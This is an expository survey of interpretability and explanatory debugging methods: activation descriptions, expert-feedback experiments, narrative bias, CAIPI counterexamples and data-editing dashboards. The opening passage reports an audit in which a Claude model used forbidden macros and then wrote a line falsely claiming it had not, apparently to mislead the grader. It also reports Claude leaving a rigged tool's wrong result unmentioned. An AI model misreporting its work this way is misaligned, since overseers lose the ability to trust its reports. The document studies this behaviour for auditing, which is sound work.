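Experiments can test such a description indirectly. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The team replaced the rabbit and related words in the description with a mouse and words to match, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation. About half the time, Claude ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". In another case, Claude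 gave the correct answer to a sum, 491, without mentioning that a rigged tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that Claude had computed the answer before using the tool, and a separate analysis of its internal features supported this. Descriptions also helped the team trace unprompted replies in Russian to faulty training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they confirm by other means. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to a specific claim when it recurs. Because the method starts from copies of the model under study, it suits models that can already generate text and would not transfer directly to an X-ray classifier.

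Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. In one training example, the task forbade macros, a kind of shortcut in code. Mythos Preview used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The descriptions suggested that the model meant this line to mislead whoever graded the task, an intention it never stated in its output. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token becomes impractical in texts of more than about ten thousand tokens, and the analyst has to choose which parts to examine.

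## How experts judge explanations and what feedback they give

A faithful explanation in the right vocabulary helps to repair a model only if someone reads it, judges it and gives the analyst usable feedback. These judgments can be wrong, and researchers can measure how often. So far they have done so mostly with crowd workers and students, and much less with physicians or biologists.

### Who receives explanations

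Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people from about thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanations and described what they would want from them. The other thirty or so described what their organisations had deployed. Explanations went most often to the engineers who built the models, who used them for debugging, and next most often to domain experts such as loan officers and content moderators. Of the eight deployments that the study lists individually, five served engineers, three served loan officers, insurance analysts or content moderators, and none served the people affected by the decisions.

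Most of the organisations with deployed explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on good practice, so they may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviews also predate the current use of language models to write explanations. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020), a workshop report, reaches the same conclusion but cites Bhatt and colleagues for it, so it adds little independent evidence. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) write in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* that feedback frequently comes from system developers or crowdsourcing workers, but they give no count.

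Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations generally treated domain experts' judgement as the implicit ground truth for explanations, even where experts were not the audience, and many tried to minimise the gap between the explanations and that judgement. This confuses whether an explanation describes the model accurately with whether the model reasons as an expert would. If the arthritis model relies on the sandbag, a heat map centred on the sandbag correctly shows the model's fault, but it will differ sharply from the radiologist's intuition. A clinic that kept changing its explanation method until the radiologist approved of the heat maps would hide that fault.

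### What people hand back

Feedback comes in several forms, and each leaves the analyst with something to work out.

| Form | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Baseball", for an e-mail that the model filed under hockey | Why the model was wrong |
| Marked region | A box moved onto a face | Which property of the region matters |
| Feature weight | The word "Stanley" should count for less | How much less, and in which contexts |
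| Rule | Never use the background | What the model should use instead |
| Free text | "Skin lines more prominent" | How to express it as data or as a penalty |

A general rule can save experts a lot of work. A plant physiologist who looked at the predictions and explanations of the sugar-beet network decided that it was always wrong to rely on the background. Schramowski and colleagues turned this decision into a mask for each of their 2,410 samples, marking everything outside the leaf tissue as irrelevant. They describe the interaction as simulated because she did not correct the explanations one at a time. The rule was easy to state because it applied to every image. A dermatologist who thinks hair is informative on some parts of the body but not on others could not give such a simple rule.

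Feature weights are the form that EluciDebug, the early e-mail program, used. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built it on a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. For two folders $c_1$ and $c_2$ and a message $d$, the odds are

$$\frac{\Pr(c_1 \mid d)}{\Pr(c_2 \mid d)} = \frac{\Pr(c_1)}{\Pr(c_2)} \prod_n \left( \frac{\Pr(w_n \mid c_1)}{\Pr(w_n \mid c_2)} \right)^{f_n},$$

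where $f_n$ is the number of times word $w_n$ occurs in the message. Suppose the hockey folder holds three times as many messages as the baseball folder, and "Stanley" is four times as probable in a hockey message. A message in which "Stanley" is the only informative word then has odds of 12 to 1 for hockey, a probability of 92%. EluciDebug displayed both parts of the calculation, with a bar chart for the folder sizes and a cloud of words sized according to their ratios.

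Kulesza and colleagues based EluciDebug's design on two groups of principles. The first is that an explanation should be sound (nothing in it is untrue) and complete (it omits nothing important) without overwhelming the reader. These goals conflict. Showing only the ten strongest of 10,000 words makes an explanation less complete, and presenting a neural network as a decision tree makes it less sound. The second group concerns corrections. Users should be able to correct the explanation directly and undo their changes easily, and the system should always act on corrections and show their effects, even small ones. In the evaluation, participants who used EluciDebug understood it 52% better than participants with a conventional system understood theirs, and they corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently.

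The principle of always honouring feedback suits e-mail sorting better than medical diagnosis. A user who wants Bob's messages about hockey in the sports folder defines the correct answer by wanting it, but a physician's opinion does not determine whether a patient has melanoma, so the physician's feedback can be wrong.

### Explanations with and without a way to respond

Unlike the conventional system, EluciDebug explained its predictions and accepted corrections to individual words. Either difference could have produced the benefit. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) varied the two separately in two experiments, each with 180 crowd workers.

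Participants imagined that they were assessing a classifier for their boss's inbox and reviewed 20 e-mails that it had sorted into hockey or baseball. Half saw the three most influential words highlighted. One third could not give feedback, one third confirmed or corrected each label, and one third named the three words that should have influenced the label most. The classifier did not change during the session, so that any difference in opinion would come from giving feedback, not from seeing an improved model. Its accuracy was 76.5% in the first experiment and 94.4% in the second.

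With the weaker classifier, explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, while the chance to give feedback had the opposite effect. The worst combination was therefore an explanation with no way to respond. But the statistical tests found no interaction between explanations and feedback, so there is no sign that being unable to respond made explanations more frustrating. Participants' comments suggest that explanations frustrated them because the highlighted words revealed how poor the classifier was. With the stronger classifier, neither factor affected frustration, but asking people to name words without showing them the classifier's own words lowered trust, compared with asking for nothing and showing nothing.

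Smith-Renner and colleagues also applied the feedback afterwards, which makes it possible to judge its quality:

| Feedback applied | Weaker classifier | Stronger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 94.4% |
| 20 labels | 83.6% | 95.1% |
| Three words for each of 20 e-mails | 86.2% | 95.8% |

Words helped more than labels, although the strong classifier had little room to improve. Seeing explanations changed the resulting accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, but it did seem to influence which words people chose. With the stronger classifier, 52% of the words given by people who had seen the classifier's own words matched those words, compared with 40% for people who had not. With the weaker classifier, the figures were 28% and 21%. The benefit of EluciDebug may therefore come more from its richer form of feedback than from its explanations. However, its users could also watch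 their corrections take effect and try again, which Smith-Renner's participants could not.

Many participants also misunderstood what happens to feedback. Among the 60 who gave none to the weaker classifier, 53% still expected it to correctly classify an e-mail it had previously misclassified, and some thought it would learn from its mistakes on its own. A specialist who comments on an explanation may likewise assume the model has changed, so the analyst should report what was done with each comment.

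Correcting a system repeatedly might also change how good it seems. In the first experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues, 107 crowd workers reviewed a simulated face detector's results on 90 photographs in three rounds. The detector was right 80% of the time in every round. Some people only judged whether each result was correct, and others also redrew the boxes around the faces. The abstract reports that giving feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy. In the experiment's statistical tests, however, the type of feedback had no significant effect on trust, and its effect on perceived accuracy fell just short of significance. The only clear difference was that people who redrew boxes believed more strongly that the detector had got worse. An earlier study by the same team had found lower trust, but the new analysis reuses that study's data for two of its four conditions, so it does not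 confirm the result independently.

Two further experiments, with 144 crowd workers and 94 computer science students, used a classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed its five most influential words. Giving feedback made no difference in these experiments. Participants thought the classifier improved over the three rounds, while those who used the face detector thought it got worse. Neither system actually changed. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that subjectivity explains the contrast, since choosing the five best words is partly a matter of opinion while the location of a face is a fact. But they did not vary subjectivity on its own. The text classifier also listed words as reasons for its answers, while a box around a face is closer to the answer itself.

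The students rated the classifier's words as more relevant in the third round than in the first, even though the words were no better and the order of the passages varied between participants. Honeycutt and colleagues think people may have adjusted their own ideas to fit the classifier's output. A physician who reviews hundreds of explanations could drift in the same way. An analyst could check for this by repeating some early cases at the end.

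### Correct predictions with wrong explanations

The loop depends on people objecting when a model is right for the wrong reasons. Schramowski and colleagues tested whether people object in such cases, using 106 volunteers recruited through Facebook and a student forum. The volunteers learned that a three-by-three grid of black and white squares is positive if both top corners are white. They then watched a simulated model classify 30 such images, with its accuracy rising in three stages from 50% to 100%.

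One group of 33 saw only predictions and correct labels. Another 36 also saw red dots on the two squares that supposedly mattered most, which were the correct corners from the sixth image onwards. The remaining 37 saw dots that settled on a wrong pair of squares from the twelfth image onwards. All three groups saw the same images and predictions, and nobody could correct the explanations.

Participants who saw wrong explanations trusted the model significantly less than those who saw correct explanations or none. Belief that the model had learned the correct rule increased with its accuracy in the latter two groups, but did not increase significantly in the group with wrong explanations, even when every prediction was correct. Correct explanations did not lead to significantly higher trust overall than no explanations, so the explanations mainly helped participants recognize when the model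 had learned a bad rule.

This result is encouraging, but the volunteers knew the rule and could compare it with two dots. Their task was reasonably similar to a radiologist's when looking at a sandbag, but much less so when looking at an unfamiliar pattern in the bone. People may also trust a model less without rejecting it. Some testers of dog-breed classifiers recommended a model even though they could see that its heat maps were wrong.

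### Whether the order of cases matters

Seeing several good explanations first might make a person careless, and seeing bad ones first might make them too suspicious. Nourani and colleagues (2021) reported that people who saw a system succeed early relied on it too much and made more mistakes. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) object that those participants chose which items to inspect and could not correct the system, unlike people in explanatory interactive learning (XIL).

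Two experiments involved 713 crowd workers in total. Each participant saw heavily blurred photographs containing a face, each with a box that supposedly showed where an image classifier had found it. They had six seconds to confirm or move the box. In the first experiment, 60% of the 40 boxes were correct. Most of the errors came early for one group and late for another, and they were evenly spread for the third.

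The order in which participants saw the model's errors made almost no difference to the quality of their feedback. In every group, participants' boxes covered an average of 75% or 76% of the true face area. Order had its clearest effect on hard photographs where the model's box was wrong. On these, the boxes of participants who had seen most errors early overlapped the model's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other groups, which suggests that they relied on the model's boxes slightly less. They reported the same level of trust as the other groups.

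The second experiment had two sessions with a supposed model update in between. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. The second session was identical for everyone, and agreement with the model was between 61% and 63% in all three groups. Participants seem to have judged the model afresh once they heard that it had changed.

Difficulty had a far larger effect than order. In the first experiment, participants' boxes covered 88% of the face in easy photographs and 62% in hard ones. When the model's box was already perfect, their final box covered 92% of the face in easy photographs but only 67% in hard ones, so people must often have moved a correct box to a worse place. Correcting ambiguous cases can therefore damage explanations that were right, and getting a second opinion on those cases probably helps more than an elaborate scheme for ordering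 them.

### Narrative bias

In all of these experiments, researchers chose which cases people saw. In XIL, an algorithm usually chooses them, and it tends to pick cases on which the model is uncertain. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, showed how this can mislead experts. If the model is confidently wrong about some kind of case, the algorithm is unlikely to select it. The expert sees the model improve and give sensible explanations on the selected cases, and concludes that it works well everywhere. The paper calls this narrative bias, because the sequence of cases and explanations forms an overly favorable story about the model.

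Their fuller paper, *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (2020), defines the bias after $T$ cases as

$$\text{NB} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t(x_t) - R_T,$$

where $L_t(x_t)$ is the model's loss on the case shown at step $t$ and $R_T$ is its expected loss over all cases at the end. Say the clinic's radiologist reviews 50 X-rays and the model is wrong on two of them, an error rate of 4%, while its error rate on all dogs is 15%. The bias is then $0.04 - 0.15 = -0.11$, and the negative sign means that the model looked better than it was.

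Popordanoska and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 941 blue points and 100 red ones, with the red points in 25 small clusters on a grid. A classifier that started with a few examples identified some of the red clusters and labelled the others blue with high confidence. After 140 rounds, the selection algorithm was still selecting points to be labelled from the edges of the clusters the classifier had already identified.

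To fix this, they let the person choose the cases after seeing a global explanation, which summarises the whole model instead of a single prediction. The software fits a small decision tree to the model's outputs and turns it into rules, usually 5 to 30. One rule from a model of hepatitis survival predicts death for patients aged 39 to 48 whose alkaline phosphatase, a liver enzyme, is above 73. A physician who finds this rule absurd looks for a patient who contradicts it and adds that patient to the training data. The analyst then retrains the model and extracts new rules.

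The summary itself limits what the expert can catch. Let $h$ be the model and $h^*$ the correct classifier, with summaries $g$ and $g^*$, and let $L$ be the share of cases on which two classifiers disagree. If a summary never disagrees with its classifier on more than a share $\rho$ of cases, then

$$L(h, h^*) \le L(h, g) + L(g, g^*) + L(g^*, h^*) \le L(g, g^*) + 2\rho.$$

Even after the expert has corrected every fault visible in the rules, so that $L(g, g^*) = 0$, the model may still be wrong on a share $2\rho$ of cases, or one in five when $\rho = 0.1$. A generalized additive model (GAM) avoids this problem because its curves are the model itself, not a summary of it.

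Popordanoska and colleagues tested the remedy with simulated people and scored the models with F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On the red and blue points, the average F1 was 0.70 when the simulated person chose cases after seeing the rules, 0.52 when the algorithm selected the most uncertain cases, and 0.47 when the simulated person chose cases without seeing any rules. Having a person choose the cases therefore helps only if that person knows where the model is weak.

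However, narrative bias was rarely a problem on 15 ordinary datasets. Selecting uncertain cases made the model look better than it was on only three, and by no more than 0.08. It made the model look worse on the other 12, as expected when an algorithm selects difficult cases. After the team planted clusters of serious, confident errors in the same datasets, the model looked better than it was on all 15. Even then, the method with rules achieved the best or joint-best F1 on only seven.

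The simulated person always knew the correct label and, in most of the tests, nearly always found the worst rule. Results remained good on several datasets when this person was less attentive, but that is little evidence of how well a tired physician would read 30 rules. Popordanoska and colleagues concede that global explanations demand more effort and propose using them only occasionally, between ordinary rounds of questions. None of the people Bhatt and colleagues interviewed had deployed a global explanation, so experts at those organisations would have had little protection against a selection of cases that made the model look better than it was.

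### How far the findings carry over to experts

The controlled studies used tasks for which almost anyone knows the answer.

| Study | People | Task | Did feedback change the model during the study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulesza and colleagues | End users | Sorting e-mail by topic | Yes |
| Smith-Renner and colleagues | 360 crowd workers | Hockey or baseball e-mails | No; applied afterwards |
| Schramowski and colleagues | 106 volunteers | Patterns of nine squares | No feedback possible |
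| Pesenti and colleagues | 713 crowd workers | Faces in blurred photographs | No |
| Honeycutt and colleagues | 251 crowd workers and 94 students | Faces; textbook passages | No |
| Popordanoska and colleagues | Simulated supervisors | Artificial and standard datasets | Yes |

These participants were experts in the sense that they could do the task well. Smith-Renner's crowd workers mislabelled only 1% of the e-mails and were unsure about 7% or 8%. Findings about how people react to a visible mistake, or what they expect to happen to their feedback, may therefore apply to a radiologist who spots a sandbag. Findings about trust are less likely to apply, because a specialist has a professional reputation and a patient to think about, and may work with the same model for months instead of twenty minutes. Honeycutt and colleagues cite earlier work in which domain experts were more likely than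 novices to examine a system's outputs before deciding whether to rely on them.

The simulated supervisors show what an algorithm could do with good feedback. They provide no evidence that people would give it.

Evidence from practising specialists, such as the dermatologists who described moles and the child-welfare screeners, is more detailed than evidence from crowd-work experiments, but it comes from few people and rarely includes a comparison group. Experts may ignore a score they disagree with, as the screeners did. The crowd-work experiments could not have revealed this, because giving feedback was the participants' job. Some later systems let specialists make corrections themselves. Healthcare experts can adjust training data with EXMOS, and GAM Changer lets specialists edit a model's curves.

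### Whether experts know the right reasons

The argument for asking experts is strongest where the data cannot show whether a model should rely on a feature, as with the agar in the sugar-beet images. The physiologist knew from outside the dataset that sugar beets in a field do not grow on agar, so she could reject that shortcut without knowing why the agar looked different under infected leaves. The shortcut would be no use in a field even if the fungus itself had changed the agar.

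She would have had more trouble saying what the network should use. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that even an expert can't be certain what a valid explanation looks like early in the disease. They therefore suggest that when experts are unsure, it may be better to rule out wrong reasons than to prescribe right ones. Their results fit this advice. After they penalised the network for using the background, it could still classify leaves without visible symptoms, using evidence in the tissue that nobody had specified.

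Experts can most safely rule out objects that have nothing to do with the task, such as tags, sandbags and agar. Rejecting a feature only because it is unfamiliar is riskier, since the feature may be a discovery. A quick judgment can be wrong even when the evidence is on the screen, as when the researcher at first rejected the correct label "missing" for a language-model feature.

Experts can also err in the other direction by accepting what they are shown. Two mild examples are the extra overlap between people's words and the classifier's in Smith-Renner's experiments, and the students' growing approval of explanations that had not changed. Forming a hypothesis first, as two of the researchers who checked feature labels did, should reduce this influence but takes more of the experts' time.

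How often experts disagree is unclear because the medical projects published only combined opinions. Schramowski and colleagues call for research on how wrong feedback affects a model. Until more of that research exists, an analyst can at least ask two specialists separately and record how sure they are of each judgment. If both say the model should not rely on the sandbag, the analyst can act on their agreement. If one thinks hair near a mole is informative and the other does not, changing the model would only build in one person's opinion, so it would be better to test the effect of hair on new images first.

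## Changing the training data

If experts agree that a model should not rely on the sandbag, the analyst can change the training examples and retrain the model. This approach suits any type of model because the training procedure stays the same. It works only if the change removes whatever made the shortcut useful for prediction.

### Which finding calls for which repair

| What the interpretation shows | Repair | Example from the veterinary clinic |
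|---|---|---|
| Influential training examples have wrong labels, or a curve behaves oddly at an impossible value | Correct the labels or codes | An age of 0 for every dog of unknown age |
| The model relies on a variable that it should never use | Remove the variable | A column stating whether staff used a sandbag |
| The model relies on a pattern that exists because some kinds of case are rare | Collect or reweight cases | Very few healthy dogs with a sandbag |
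| The model relies on an irrelevant part of the input that software can change separately | Add counterexamples | The sandbag in the picture |

Wrong labels and codes are easy to correct when someone can still look up the right values, but often nobody can. The analyst can mark the clinic's false ages as missing, but can't recover the real ones, just as nobody can recover the unrecorded heart rates in the pneumonia data. Filling the gaps with the average age would make each of these dogs look like a typical seven-year-old. Deleting their records might remove most of the strays from the data.

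Removing a variable is quick, but other variables may carry the same information. Suppose the clinic's records show a sandbag for 40 of 50 arthritic dogs and 10 of 50 healthy ones. A model that uses only this column is right for 80 of the 100 dogs. The records also list the X-ray room, and staff used room B for 90% of the pictures with a sandbag and 10% of those without one. Room B therefore accounts for 37 arthritic and 13 healthy dogs. After the analyst deletes the sandbag column, the model can still be right for 74 dogs by using the room. The analyst can check for this problem by training a second model to predict the deleted variable from the remaining ones. If the second model predicts it well, the deletion may achieve little.

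Reweighting keeps every variable. The weights that balanced the test data for classifiers of skin images can also balance training data, but they become unreliable when exceptions to the pattern are very rare. If 40 arthritic dogs and only one healthy dog have a sandbag in their X-rays, the healthy dog's X-ray gets a weight of 41. It then counts as much as the other 40 together, and the model may learn the peculiarities of that one dog. If there are no exceptions, there is nothing to reweight, and the clinic has to collect new cases. This is easy for the sandbag, since the staff can lay one over the legs of some healthy dogs.

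New cases are harder to get when a dataset lacks a whole group of patients. In *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025), healthcare experts helped generate artificial data for underrepresented groups. Five gave feedback on an early version of the system, and 35 took part in the evaluation. Generated patients can fill a gap in the data, but they reflect the experts' assumptions about the missing group and those built into the generator, which data from real patients could contradict.

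### The CAIPI algorithm

A counterexample is a copy of a training example with an irrelevant part changed and the label kept. Teso and Kersting generate such copies with their algorithm CAIPI. The name is short for caipirinha, a cocktail made with limes, because the algorithm uses LIME for its explanations. It starts with a set $\mathcal{L}$ of labelled examples, a larger set $\mathcal{U}$ of unlabelled ones and a limit of $T$ rounds. Its eleven lines are:

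1. Train a model $f$ on $\mathcal{L}$.
2. Begin a round.
3. Select an example $x$ from $\mathcal{U}$, typically one on which the model is uncertain.
4. Compute the prediction $\hat{y} = f(x)$.
5. Compute an explanation $\hat{z}$ of the prediction. With LIME, this is a short list of parts of the input, each with a weight $w_j$.
6. Show $x$, $\hat{y}$ and $\hat{z}$ to the expert, who returns the correct label $y$ and a correction $C$.
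7. Turn $C$ into counterexamples.
8. Add $x$ and the counterexamples, with their labels, to $\mathcal{L}$, and remove them from $\mathcal{U}$.
9. Train the model again on the enlarged $\mathcal{L}$.
10. Start another round, unless $T$ rounds have passed or the model is good enough.
11. Return the final model.

The correction in line 6 is a set of parts:

$$C = \{\, j : |w_j| > 0 \text{ and the expert believes part } j \text{ is irrelevant} \,\}.$$

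The expert therefore only has to reject parts that the explanation lists, and need not say what the model should have used. In line 7, the algorithm makes $c$ copies for each rejected part, which gives $c\,|C|$ new examples.

Suppose the model correctly predicts arthritis for a dog, and LIME lists the joint, the sandbag and the metal letter that marks the left side of the picture. The radiologist rejects the sandbag and the letter, so $|C| = 2$. With $c = 3$, the algorithm adds $3 \times 2 = 6$ copies, all labelled "arthritis". In three of them a different pattern replaces the sandbag, and in the other three a different pattern replaces the letter. Including the original image, the radiologist's one answer gives seven labelled examples.

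Each copy changes only one part, so a model that predicts arthritis whenever it finds either a sandbag or a letter would still classify all six copies correctly. An analyst who suspects such a rule can add copies in which both parts change.

Teso and Kersting suggest changing a part by randomising it, setting it to an alternative value, or replacing it with the same part from another training example of the same class. The last option does not remove a shortcut that the whole class shares. If every X-ray of an arthritic dog shows a sandbag at the lower edge, copying that edge from another arthritic dog's X-ray replaces one sandbag with another.

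Randomising has its own risks. If the radiologist has corrected only images of arthritic dogs, and the analyst fills the sandbag's area in those images with random grey pixels, every image with a noisy patch is labelled "arthritis" and the model can learn to associate noise with arthritis. Making similar copies of healthy dogs' images prevents this, but the copies are still unlike any image the model will receive from a clinic. In a table of measurements, a random weight next to an unchanged height and body mass index describes a patient who cannot exist. Some shortcuts also cannot be randomised without hiding features the model needs. Noise over an ovarian follicle would hide its size, but also the cell layers that the network is supposed to count, so the analyst would have to enlarge or shrink the follicle instead.

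LIME samples altered inputs at random, so it sometimes gives different explanations for the same prediction. Teso and Kersting ran it ten times for each prediction and kept the parts it selected most often. They also recommend hiding explanations during the first rounds, when the model is poor and its explanations may confuse the expert.

### Why counterexamples turn a linear boundary

The effect is easiest to see in the earlier linear model, with weights $w = (w_1, w_2)$ for the narrowed joint and the sandbag and a constant $b$. Suppose the training data contain one arthritic dog with both features, at $(1, 1)$, and one healthy dog with neither, at $(-1, -1)$. A support vector machine (SVM) places the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. It does this by finding the smallest weights that give every arthritic dog a score of at least $1$ and every healthy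 dog a score of at most $-1$. Here they are $w = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ with $b = 0$, so the boundary runs diagonally between the two dogs and the sandbag counts as much as the joint.

The analyst now adds a counterexample at $(1, -1)$, a copy of the arthritic dog without the sandbag. The old model gives it a score of $0$, which is too low. The smallest weights that satisfy all three requirements are $w = (1, 0)$, again with $b = 0$. The original and its copy both score exactly $1$, and subtracting one score from the other gives

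$$w_1(1 - 1) + w_2\big(1 - (-1)\big) = 2w_2 = 0.$$

On a plot with the joint on the horizontal axis and the sandbag on the vertical axis, the original lies directly above its copy. Both are now equally far from the boundary, so the boundary must be vertical too. Adding or removing a sandbag, which moves a point up or down, no longer changes the score.

Teso and Kersting make the same argument for pairs of counterexamples. If two copies $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{x}'$ of an image both lie exactly at the required distance from the boundary, then

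$$\langle w, \phi(\bar{x}) - \phi(\bar{x}') \rangle = 0,$$

where $\phi$ lists the features of an input. The copies differ only in the irrelevant part, so the weights must be perpendicular to the direction in which that part varies. Copies that lie further from the boundary have no effect on it. Teso and Kersting therefore suggest that it may be more efficient to generate only copies that would change the current model.

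This argument applies to linear models when a straight boundary can separate the classes, and even then the benefit depends on how training penalises the weights. Teso and Kersting tested this on images of five by five coloured squares. Under one rule, an image was positive if its four corners had the same colour. Under another, it was positive if the three middle squares of the top row all had different colours. Every image satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could fit the labels by learning either rule. The features recorded, for each pair of squares, whether their colours matched.

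Counterexamples can steer a model only towards a rule that it is able to learn. A standard SVM, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, had difficulty learning either rule, and the counterexamples had little effect on it. Squared penalties favour many small weights over a few large ones, whereas each rule involves only a few pairs of squares. Counterexamples had a clear effect on an SVM that penalises the absolute values of the weights instead, which pushes many of them to zero. Without counterexamples, this SVM relied more on the rule about the top row, but counterexamples in favour of the corners moved it towards the corner rule.

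### The decoy test

The best-known experiment with counterexamples uses Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of fashion products in ten classes. Teso and Kersting added a decoy patch of four by four pixels to a randomly chosen corner of every picture. The patch's shade depended on the class in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures, so a network that relied on it would fail the test.

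They then made $c$ copies of every training picture with a random shade in the patch, and trained a simple neural network on the originals and the copies. For comparison, they also trained the network with an explanation penalty, which discourages reliance on the patch without adding any data. Schramowski and colleagues later published the accuracies on both sets of pictures:

| Correction | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
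|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 48% |
| 1 counterexample per image | 93% | 82% |
| 3 counterexamples per image | 92% | 85% |
| 5 counterexamples per image | 92% | 85% |
| Explanation penalty | 89% | 85% |

One copy per picture provided most of the benefit, and going from three to five added nothing. Training accuracy fell because the network could no longer rely on the patch, so someone comparing only training accuracy would have chosen the defective network.

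The conditions were close to ideal. A program simulated the user, identifying every irrelevant pixel and never rejecting a relevant one. It also corrected every training picture, whereas a real expert would see only a small selection. Adding three copies of each picture made the training set four times as large. The copies had random patches, as the test pictures did, so the repair matched the test exactly. A real expert who notices a sandbag cannot know what will lie in the same place at another clinic.

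Teso and Kersting acknowledge that real corrections may be incomplete or wrong, and suggest giving counterexamples less weight in that case. The decoy test doesn't show how well this would work. They also tried CAIPI on online posts about atheism and Christianity, again with a simulated user, which treated about a fifth of the words as relevant and corrected the model whenever LIME listed any others. The explanations were consistently better with corrections than without, both for the posts the algorithm selected and for the test posts.

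### Healthcare experts who edit the data

In CAIPI, the expert comments on single predictions and the software changes the data. *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) let healthcare experts change the data themselves after seeing explanations of the whole model or the whole dataset. The model predicted diabetes from eight measurements, such as blood glucose and body mass index. Its data came from 768 women, and many of the measurements had impossible values of zero.

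The experts could repair the data in two ways. In manual configuration, they chose which variables to keep and set upper and lower limits for each, for example to exclude patients over 80. In automated configuration, they selected problems from a list, such as outliers or unequal class sizes, and the software corrected them. One of the software's methods was SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the smaller class.

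The quantitative study compared three dashboards among 70 healthcare experts, including nurses, paramedics and trainees, who had 15 minutes to make the model as accurate as possible. One dashboard explained the data, showing each variable's distribution, warnings about extreme values and an overall quality score. Another explained the model with SHAP importance scores and a few decision rules. The third combined the two. An attempt counted as successful if it raised accuracy above the starting value.

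| Dashboard | People | Share who raised accuracy | Successful manual attempts | Successful automated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 25 | 59% | 64% | 43% |
| Model only | 27 | 40% | 46% | 34% |
| Both | 18 | 89% | 75% | 59% |

The people with the combined dashboard were significantly more accurate than either of the other groups, but found the task more demanding. Data explanations alone were not significantly better than model explanations alone. The figures for these two groups contain an error. The paper probably swapped either the percentages or the group sizes, because 59.25% fits 16 people out of 27 and 40% fits 10 out of 25.

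Neither trust nor understanding differed measurably between the dashboards. The only evidence of greater trust comes from the qualitative study's interviews with 30 other healthcare experts. Nineteen of them said openness about problems in the data was important for understanding and trust, and twelve said the same of being able to change the data. Explanations of the data therefore made people feel more confident, but only combining them with explanations of the model led to significantly better models. Because every group saw explanations, the study cannot show how well people would have done without any.

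The interviews help to explain why importance scores were of little use on their own. Sixteen participants found explanations of the model insufficient and hard to act on. They already had opinions about which measurements matter in diabetes, and a ranking did not show them what was wrong with the data, but explanations of the data could. One participant saw the many zeros and concluded that they probably came from a fault in the system, not from the patients. A finding like this calls for correcting codes.

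*Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025) followed this up with 74 healthcare experts. Everyone saw the combined dashboard, but half could only configure the data manually and half could only use automated corrections. After ten minutes, 84% of the manual group had raised the model's accuracy, compared with 67% of the automated group. Manual configuration took more clicks. Trust did not change significantly in either group, and people who achieved higher accuracy did not trust the model significantly more. The manual group answered more questions about the system correctly afterwards than before, but did not improve significantly more than the automated group.

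Both studies measured success by accuracy, which is a questionable measure of whether a repair was right. In the 2024 study, the dashboard displayed accuracy on the test data, and participants could try many settings and keep the best. Some of their improvement may therefore reflect a chance fit to those patients. Accuracy can also fall after a useful repair. If balancing the classes helps the model find five more patients with diabetes but causes seven more false alarms, it makes two fewer correct predictions, though a clinic might welcome the change. Measuring success by accuracy may therefore have put the automated group at a disadvantage.

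Participants also worried about doing harm. Some people in the 2025 study made the model worse, and one thought it too risky to change medical data directly. In the 2024 interviews, most of those who saw only explanations of the model had similar doubts. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend that other experts approve each change and that the system keep a history so that anyone can undo a mistake.

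### Stock phrases and unexpected languages

A language model's training data may contain millions of texts, so the first problem is finding the ones that caused a particular behaviour. Two recent investigations did this, one starting from the data and the other from the model's activations.

Jiang and colleagues found Tulu 3's stock phrase, "I hope it is correct", by searching its training data. They took 10,000 of the prompt-response pairs used to fine-tune the model and looked for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in the prompts that tended to occur with particular features in the responses. Features for mathematics, lists and the typesetting language LaTeX in a prompt tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the response. The researchers read the pairs and found that this correlation arose because answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase. A language model that searched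 the same data for correlations did not find this one.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether Tulu 3 had learned the habit by writing new prompts that varied five properties that might trigger the phrase. The model tended to produce the phrase when a problem had several parts and involved a character. It sometimes did so for programming problems with these properties, so the habit had spread beyond mathematics. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from the same model family, never used the phrase.

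The phrase came from a formatting instruction to the language model that generated the training answers. Jiang and colleagues could not tell whether the developers wanted Tulu 3 to learn it. If the developers did not, a simple repair would be to delete one sentence from each answer and keep the rest. Deleting the whole pairs would also remove useful mathematics. Jiang and colleagues do not report trying either repair.

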